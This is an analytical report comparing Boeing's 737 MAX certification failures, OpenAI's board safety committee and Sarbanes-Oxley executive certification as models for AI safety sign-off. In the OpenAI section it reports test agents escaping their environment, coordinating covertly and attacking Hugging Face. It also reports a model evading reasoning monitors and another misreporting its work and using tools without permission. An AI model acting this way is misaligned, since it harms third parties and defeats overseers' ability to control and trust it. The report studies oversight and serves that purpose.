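The FAA could still remove a certifier for poor work, but it rarely did. In one case under the older system, more than three years passed between the agency's first concerns about an engineer and its decision not to renew his appointment.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff. About 24 were engineers, roughly one for every 60 of Boeing's in-house certifiers, and they also had certification work of their own. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

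### A plane to match the A320neo

In December 2010, Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that it was hard to find a business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that a completely new plane was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By the end of August 2011, Boeing had launched the re-engined 737 with commitments for 496 planes. An industry analyst estimated that developing it would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

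Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the programme later called it an "excitement generator". Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one part of its electronics testing to save money. After the first flight, it gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule.

Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing made this a design objective. In its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option. This gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid a stricter training requirement, the opposite of the incentive created by a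 bond that a company forfeits if its safety claim proves false.

### What the certifiers knew about MCAS

The MAX's larger engines and their position on the wing made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could repeatedly force the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

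Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Federal guidance allowed four seconds for a response. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic".

The House committee traced what certifiers knew about this and related problems, and what became of the information.

| Date | What at least one certifier knew | What happened |
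|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, to avoid a "greater certification and training impact" | The certifier agreed, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of the plan |
| 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| 2015–2018 | A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond | At least four certifiers knew, and none told the FAA |
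| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly and work against the pilot | Boeing found no real violation of a requirement and made minor changes, without telling the FAA of the concern |
| 2017 | An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes | A certifier accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020, and did not tell the FAA |

Boeing disputes the first of these. Its lawyer told the committee that participants in the 2013 meeting had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But in the meeting's record, using the name inside Boeing is separate from describing the system externally as an addition to something older.

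In several of these cases, certifiers noticed the danger and raised it with colleagues, who explained it away, and the concern went no further. The rules generally didn't require certifiers to report worries to the FAA, only to determine whether the design complied, so a certifier could meet the requirements without the FAA learning of the danger.

The chief project engineer, who had authority over the design, was poorly informed too. In March 2016, he approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. He later told the committee that he hadn't known MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. The worked example of delay in the first section assumed that a developer knows whether its own model is safe. The engineer who approved Boeing's change didn't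 know whether it was safe, so others couldn't learn that from his approval.

Hours after that change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the change, because FAA test pilots in another office who knew about it did not tell them. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

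The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed with 189 people aboard. The FAA did not begin its first detailed analysis of the software until January 2019. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed that March after a similar failure, killing 157. Other failures besides the certifiers' silence also contributed. For example, the crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight had met the same fault and survived by switching off power to the controls that MCAS was moving, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

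It's also uncertain how the FAA would have responded to a warning. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, including lightning protection on the 787 and rudder cables on the MAX. Pressure from a manufacturer can influence the regulator as well as the certifier.

### How many felt pressure

In November 2016, near the peak of certification work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed its certification unit, and more than 520 members took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Among those who reported pressure, 80% had experienced it more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their duties to the FAA and their work as Boeing's own experts.

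The committee writes in one place that the 39% had "experienced" undue pressure and in another that they had "perceived potential" undue pressure, which is weaker. The survey also covered only about a third of the unit, if the unit was then close to its later size of 1,500. People who had felt pressure may have been more willing to answer, or more afraid to. But even if nobody else in the unit had felt any, about 200 certifiers had, or roughly one in seven, though we can't tell from the survey how many gave in.

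Boeing's chief executive replied that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure, but he didn't address the 29% who feared the consequences of reporting it. The former head of the MAX programme and its chief project engineer both knew of the survey and dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

Boeing's enormous stake in the plane's safety did not protect the certifiers' judgement. Heavy penalties for being wrong have little effect on people who are confident that they're right. By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, while the most it could lose under the Southwest contract was about 2% of that. A manager who thought that avoiding simulator training added less than a 2% chance of such a disaster could therefore have considered it a good bet financially.

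### A compliant plane

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that process had gaps. FAA guidance did not adequately address adding new technology to an old design, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

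This finding is a problem for relying on internal sign-off, because a certifier can truthfully attest that a product meets a standard that doesn't cover the danger. Certification formally addressed whether the MAX complied with the standard, but passengers needed to know whether the plane was safe.

In 2015, two years before the MAX's approval, the Inspector General found that the FAA had no sound method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee delegated work, and that its inspectors often caught paperwork errors rather than serious hazards. In February 2017, a month before the approval, unions representing FAA staff warned that a company facing large financial incentives would not always judge its own compliance correctly.

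In 2021, the Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The office still doubted that the FAA could spot the next serious problem at Boeing's certification unit. *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (Insurance Journal, 2021) reported that limited engineering resources were still part of the problem. The office said that "much work remains", as quoted in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

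### The case for delegation

Regulators around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers such as Boeing because their engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider could. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If the government certified planes itself, it would need a much larger FAA, which would probably have to recruit many of its new staff from the same companies.

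The other main argument for delegation is that US commercial flying was very safe under that system. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA figure that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over the 20 years before 2018. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death.

The safety record is stronger evidence for delegation in general than for the version Boeing used. The FAA did not fully introduce that version until 2009, so about half of the 20-year improvement came under the older system, in which the FAA chose the certifiers. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control presumably contributed too. The American figures also exclude both MAX crashes, because the airlines were foreign.

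Delegation seems to work well for familiar, low-risk matters, which is what the FAA intended it for, but MCAS was new and could overpower the pilot. An international review after the crashes found that the FAA had at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated this responsibility to Boeing as well.

### Repairs since 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. Under the act, the FAA must approve each new certifier selected by a manufacturer of large passenger planes. The company may not stop certifiers from talking to the agency, and a supervisor who interferes with their work breaks the law. If a system can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, the manufacturer must disclose how it works and how it might fail. The FAA also can't delegate findings on a critical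 design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to that feature.

These rules closely match the MCAS failures and may be too specific, since the next dangerous feature may look different. They also let Boeing keep paying the certifiers. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the certifiers' unit. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

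Boeing still tried to influence its examiners after the two crashes. To decide whether the MAX could fly again, the FAA ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

The FAA's strongest response was to take away some of Boeing's authority. It took over the final checks on every new MAX in 2019 and on every 787 in 2022. In September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors began issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Both reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify all of these planes. The decision followed an eight-month safety review, according to Walsh (2026) in *FAA Allows Boeing To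 Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

Alternating weeks is a clever way to test an internal certifier, because the regulator can compare its own results with the company's. But Boeing knew when its work was being compared and had strong reason to behave well until it got its powers back. The restored authority also covers the final inspection of individual planes, whereas the MCAS failure arose in the approval of a design. Good inspection results are therefore weak evidence of whether certifiers would now speak up about a similar design problem.

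The FAA has also used a cruder tool, a production limit. It held Boeing to 38 planes a month after a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, and has since raised the limit to 47. Such a limit directly reduces race pressure, because a factory gains less by rushing if it isn't allowed to build more planes.

### What carries over to an AI company

An AI company's safety officer has the same basic problem as Boeing's certifiers, because the company whose product they judge also pays them. The 2016 survey suggests that many people in this position will feel pressure, even where the law recognises their role and the company trains managers to respect it. A safety officer who also helps run the business has the same dual role that Boeing's certifiers found confusing.

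The officer can also fail as Boeing's chief project engineer did, by approving something without learning what junior staff know. A company could reduce this risk by requiring its evaluators to send surprising results straight to the officer and to someone outside the company. They should report any result that undermines an important assumption, such as the ten-second response in Boeing's simulator, whether or not it breaks a rule.

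A major difference is that an AI company can rewrite its own safety framework, whereas Boeing needed the FAA to agree to any exception it lobbied for. Boeing won an exception that spared the MAX a modern crew-alerting system on grounds of cost and practicality. Aviation also spreads the judgement among many specialists, who leave records that investigators can later piece together, while a single officer's approval may leave much less to examine.

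Most importantly, the certifiers exercise the FAA's authority, which the FAA can take back. Boeing went more than six years without full control of the final checks on the MAX, and regained it only after government inspectors had compared their findings with its own. The risk of losing this authority gives a manufacturer a continuing reason to protect the integrity of its certifiers, although here the FAA used its power only after people had died. Outsiders have no similar power over an AI safety officer whose authority comes from the company. To create it, a law would have to let a regulator suspend a developer's right to approve its own models, and the regulator would need staff who could run the evaluations themselves, as the FAA had inspectors who could take over Boeing's checks.

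## OpenAI's board safety committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model. Its members are part-time directors who don't run the business, so they should feel less pressure to meet a launch deadline than an executive such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also had an obligation to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep this arrangement, which makes it harder to drop than a voluntary policy. But outsiders have seen very little of the committee's work, even in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems and released a more capable model six weeks later.

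### The checks that failed first

OpenAI's earlier check on releases was the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before that board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. According to the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not brought up the breach, and one OpenAI director learned of it only because an employee mentioned it after a long board meeting.

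The other episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the safety board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression. Altman may have misled her or misunderstood a conversation, and it would be hard to tell which afterwards.

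On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out then left the board.

People still disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's firing. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety. Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which came to trial in 2026, produced sworn evidence but did not settle the question. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had compiled a 52-page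 memo against Altman, said in a deposition for the case that much of his material came from Murati and that he had not checked all of it with the people involved.

Whoever was right, the directors relied on the chief executive for information and learned of lapses by chance. Removing the chief executive was also far too drastic a response to a dispute about safety reviews. It threatened employees' jobs and shares, which gave them good reason to resist. Delaying one model by a month threatens much less, and a board can do it more than once.

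### From advice to a veto

The committee began as an advisory body that made recommendations to the full board, starting with a review due in 90 days. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, with Bret Taylor, the board's chair, as its chair and Altman as a member. Sutskever and Jan Leike had just left the company, and Leike, a safety researcher, accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's role on the committee could attract scrutiny, since he would be helping to judge his own management.

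Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it would have authority to delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. It held that authority "along with the full board", on which Altman still sat.

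A year later, OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The California and Delaware attorneys general let it go ahead in return for a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring, counts 20 of them. These matter most here:

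- When the corporation's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the corporation to reduce a risk, up to halting a release.
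- Its chair may not be a director of the corporation but can observe that board's meetings.
- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The more important change may be to who can take those powers away. Anthropic's board can amend the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the company's Trust, but OpenAI made its commitments to two law enforcement officials, who meet its leaders regularly and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a change of control or a new mission for the corporation.

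It is harder to judge how well the contract protects the committee, because OpenAI hasn't published it. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the company has never said what it counts as a safety or security decision, or whether the committee's rights would continue after a stock market listing.

The ban on considering profit offers some protection against race pressure, because it gives directors a legal reason to resist commercial arguments. But outsiders can't observe what directors consider, and a director who wants a release for the revenue can usually find another reason for it. For example, a director could sincerely argue from the mission that if OpenAI is more careful than its rivals, humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead of them, which requires releasing on time. Anthropic has an extra check on arguments of this kind, but OpenAI's agreements, as far as anyone has described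 them, contain none.

### Two requests in a courtroom

In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer, saying the committee's proceedings were confidential. Six months later he answered a similar question under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. He testified that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times the committee asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answers delayed the model. He also said the company had not pushed back.

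Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does anything. It deserves more weight than a company announcement because lying in court is a crime, which made a false answer far riskier for him than a false press release. He had some interest in making his committee sound effective, but if he had invented the number, he would probably have chosen one higher than two.

Kolter didn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. Both requests came before his testimony on May 12, 2026, so they aren't evidence about that summer. He also spoke of requests, whereas the agreements let the committee require a halt. If the company agreed both times without argument, nobody knows what would happen if it wanted to refuse. Perhaps the company will never refuse, because executives know they would lose. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company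 little harm.

The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. If engineers expect the committee to ask for a missing test, they will probably run it beforehand, so an effective veto might go unused for years. A low number of formal delays could therefore mean either that the committee is effective or that it is timid.

### The breach at Hugging Face

A power to stop releases is of little use if a model causes harm before anyone proposes to release it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol. Another, which OpenAI had not released or named, also played a key role, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

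*Not For Private Gain* reconstructs the incident from OpenAI's technical report, press coverage and a conference talk by OpenAI staff. About 1,200 agents, copies of the models working separately on assigned tasks, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's live servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

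| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin using an improvised message board inside OpenAI |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that they don't need to stop it |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses that someone has attacked it |
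| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. It had software for monitoring models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations.

The committee's veto over releases could not have prevented any of this, but its wider powers might have. The agreements cover model development as well as deployment, and resuming the evaluations on July 7 looks like a safety and security decision. To act, though, the committee would have needed someone to tell it about the crashed server or the message board. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone did. The company has said only that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

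If the committee knew about the earlier warnings and let the tests continue, its judgement was poor. If it didn't know, the directors depended on executives to tell them about a breach, much as their predecessors had in 2022. Boeing's chief project engineer was in a similar position when he approved the change to MCAS. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date the committee first heard about the escaping agents.

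### Slowing and releasing Astra

OpenAI was already preparing a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the attack. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

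Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. The framework required this, so in principle the company was following a rule. It had also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. On August 28, it restarted the large run it had paused. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

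That last declaration is a safety attestation in the full sense, and OpenAI offered some evidence for it. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, researchers gave each model very difficult tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

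OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers instructed it to. This was awkward to admit six weeks after an incident in which monitoring had failed, and the admission makes the rest of the document more believable.

On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revision clarified how the test modelled on Hugging Face related to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The caution is fair, and anyone deciding whether to release the model would have wanted to hear it beforehand. Perhaps the committee did, since its members may have seen much more than the public version.

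The Preparedness Framework did not say what safeguards a Critical model would need, because OpenAI had intended to specify them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having specified them and was improvising its protections. It also considers the separate framework OpenAI wrote for legal compliance weaker still. The protections may have been good, but whoever judged them sufficient in September had no threshold set before the results came in, and OpenAI already had a finished product waiting for release.

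It is hard to establish who that was. OpenAI's announcements use "we" throughout, and none of them mentions the committee. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, presented the Critical rating to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch briefing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A TechCrunch report, which appeared in Ukrainian as *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), described the committee as having the final say over releases such as Astra. TechCrunch also asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the summer's incidents, and got no reply.

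Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and the board's safety committee can review it. So the most likely account is that management decided to release Astra and the committee either approved or did not object, though no public record shows which.

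### Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

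OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra over its own test results, before any outsider had complained about the model. This is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can stop a release shortly before launch, with rivals close behind. It is better evidence than the Astra slowdown, which followed an embarrassing public failure and ended after about four weeks.

Still, the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, and its *Recent news* page shows that it introduced another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. A developer that cared less about public safety might have dropped it after seeing the same test results, so the decision may not meet the separating condition.

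We also learn little about the committee from the episode. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain, speaking for the company, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither she nor anyone else is known to have said that the committee asked for the decision or discussed it. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the news in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but wanted a way to find out how the company makes such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd to debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

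| Decision | Who appears to have made it | What the public knows of the committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays before May 2026 | The committee requested them and the company agreed | Kolter's testimony, without models, dates or reasons |
| Resuming the cybersecurity evaluations, July 7 | OpenAI staff, whom the company has not named | Nothing |
| Slowing Astra, August | Management, applying the Preparedness Framework | Nothing |
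| Releasing Astra, September 3 | Management, presumably with the committee's consent | It reportedly has the final say |
| Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Management, after researchers raised concerns | Nothing |

Only two stops have been publicly traced to the committee, and their details remain secret. The stops whose details are public seem to have been management's decisions. They reflect well on OpenAI's safety staff, but outsiders shouldn't count them as uses of the committee's veto.

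### Who does the committee's work?

The committee's members all have other commitments, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, though it did find several people hired to give away money. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The lawyers read this as a sign that OpenAI has partly forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. They may be making too much of it, because the question was about staff for safety research. But if the committee had staff, Taylor, who chairs both boards, would have been the natural person to mention them.

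The workload is heavy for part-time directors. In the eight weeks from September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, published safety information on two more models and a line of always-on agents, dropped GPT-6.1 Astra and introduced GPT-6.1 Terra. It was also investigating the worst security incident in its history. The Astra system card alone covers dozens of tests. Five people without staff can read a summary of that material and ask good questions, but they can't rerun tests or look for ones that management left out of the briefing.

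Another problem is that most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board. In November 2025, this was true of every committee member except Kolter. A director with both roles must ignore shareholders' interests when judging whether a model is safe, but consider revenue when approving the budget. The attorneys general require such directors to take annual training on their separate duties, which seems unlikely to change much. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, also run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. Neither is known to sit on the committee.

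The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find at least one director besides Kolter who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. He seems to meet the requirement, since the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He left in 2021 to found a research centre on AI alignment, and later worked on AI standards for the US government.

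Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he joined because he thought OpenAI could substantially reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI if the company "rises to the occasion". He put that risk at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three, but warned that the numbers only expressed his personal beliefs. He argued that AI might soon automate AI research and speed it up enormously, and that developers train their agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to deceive people and evade control. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

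Christiano gives the committee a second member who can argue with OpenAI's researchers about alignment on equal terms. He published such numbers on the day he joined, so he also seems unlikely to approve things out of politeness. His reputation is at stake, because his resignation would be news around the world. But he has only one vote on what appears to be a committee of five, and three of the other members probably still sit on the company's board. OpenAI is not known to have changed the committee's membership or powers since.

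### What a hidden veto is worth

The committee's approval is evidence that a model is safe only if the committee is more likely to block unsafe models than safe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI proposes 20 models, four of them unsafe. If the committee blocks two of the unsafe models, two of the 18 released models are unsafe, which lowers the unsafe share from 20% to 11%. If it instead blocks two models at random, an average of 3.6 of the 18 released models are unsafe, which is still 20%, so its approval provides no evidence of safety.

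Both chairs could truthfully testify to two delays. To tell the committees apart, an outsider would need to know which models they delayed and why, but Kolter left out those details.

OpenAI has decent reasons to keep some of this private. If the committee objected to a model because of a security flaw, publishing the objection could help an attacker. Engineers may also speak more freely to directors who won't repeat what they say. These reasons justify withholding particular facts for a while, but not hiding whether the committee voted at all. In 2025 Kolter treated even the existence of a delay as confidential. In 2026 he gave the number of delays in open court because a hostile co-founder had sued, and the disclosure seems to have done no harm.

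A veto can support an attestation even if it is rarely used, but it adds only a little to the company's word if nobody can see it. OpenAI's claim that Astra's safeguards are sufficient still rests mostly on its own tests and its own reading of the results. The committee's existence makes that claim somewhat more credible, because part-time directors with a legal duty to ignore profit are better than no check. I would hesitate to rate its credibility higher while the public can't tell whether the directors voted.

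Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his own committee could easily be held to that standard. Each system card could state whether the committee had reviewed the model, what it had read, how its members voted and whether it had asked for changes. A fuller account of each delay could follow a year later, when the security details were out of date. None of this would delay a release, so OpenAI can't cite competition as a reason not to do it.

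## Executives who certify under penalty: the Sarbanes–Oxley Act and AI safety law

Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee was unusually believable because he gave it under oath. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, puts the heads of public companies in a similar position. It requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify every annual and quarterly financial report, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. California now penalises AI developers for false safety statements too, but it fines the company and does not require an executive to sign them.

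### What the executives sign

Section 302 of the Act, now in Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code, covers the basic certificate. Both officers state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, it leaves out nothing whose absence would make it misleading, and its figures fairly present the company's condition.

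The officers also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures that catch errors and fraud. Without this part of the certificate, an executive could avoid penalties by staying ignorant. The officers must have designed the controls so that others in the company tell them anything material, and must have evaluated the controls within the previous 90 days. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency in the controls and any fraud by managers, however small.

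Boeing's chief project engineer didn't know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, so he could honestly have signed a statement limited to his own knowledge. It would have been harder for him to swear that he had set up a system for learning what his engineers knew.

Section 404 adds a yearly report in which management assesses those controls, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives its own opinion of them. Section 906 adds a second certificate with criminal penalties, set out in the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2015). An officer who signs knowing that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. For signing "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. According to an article in the Business Crimes Bulletin (2002), the section appears to set no criminal penalty for failing to certify at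 all. This omission makes some sense, because an executive with doubts needs an alternative to lying, and a missing signature would alarm investors anyway.

Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses and share awards they received, and any profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the 12 months after the false report came out. Unlike a fixed fine, the repayment grows with the gains the executives have already received from lying.

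A chief executive cannot personally check all the accounts of a large multinational company, so many companies built a chain of lower-level certificates. Divisional managers and accountants sign similar statements for their superiors, who rely on them when they sign their own. The chain gives junior managers a formal occasion to object. It also gives the chief executive written evidence that subordinates vouched for the numbers.

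### Did investors learn anything from the signatures?

A month before the Act became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created something close to a natural experiment. The SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* (2002) required the top two officers of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they couldn't. The deadline for 688 of the companies was August 14.

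In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied those 688 companies and found no significant share price response when officers signed the oaths or when they failed to. Trading volume and price volatility didn't change significantly either. If the oaths had given investors new information, prices should have risen when officers signed and fallen when others failed to. Haslem's explanation, reported by Florida State University (2007), was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

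Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, notes that more than 95% of the companies facing the order's August deadline certified on time. All the others were in bankruptcy proceedings or had accounting troubles that the press had already covered. Because nearly every company certified, investors couldn't use certification to tell honest companies from dishonest ones, and they already distrusted the few that didn't certify.

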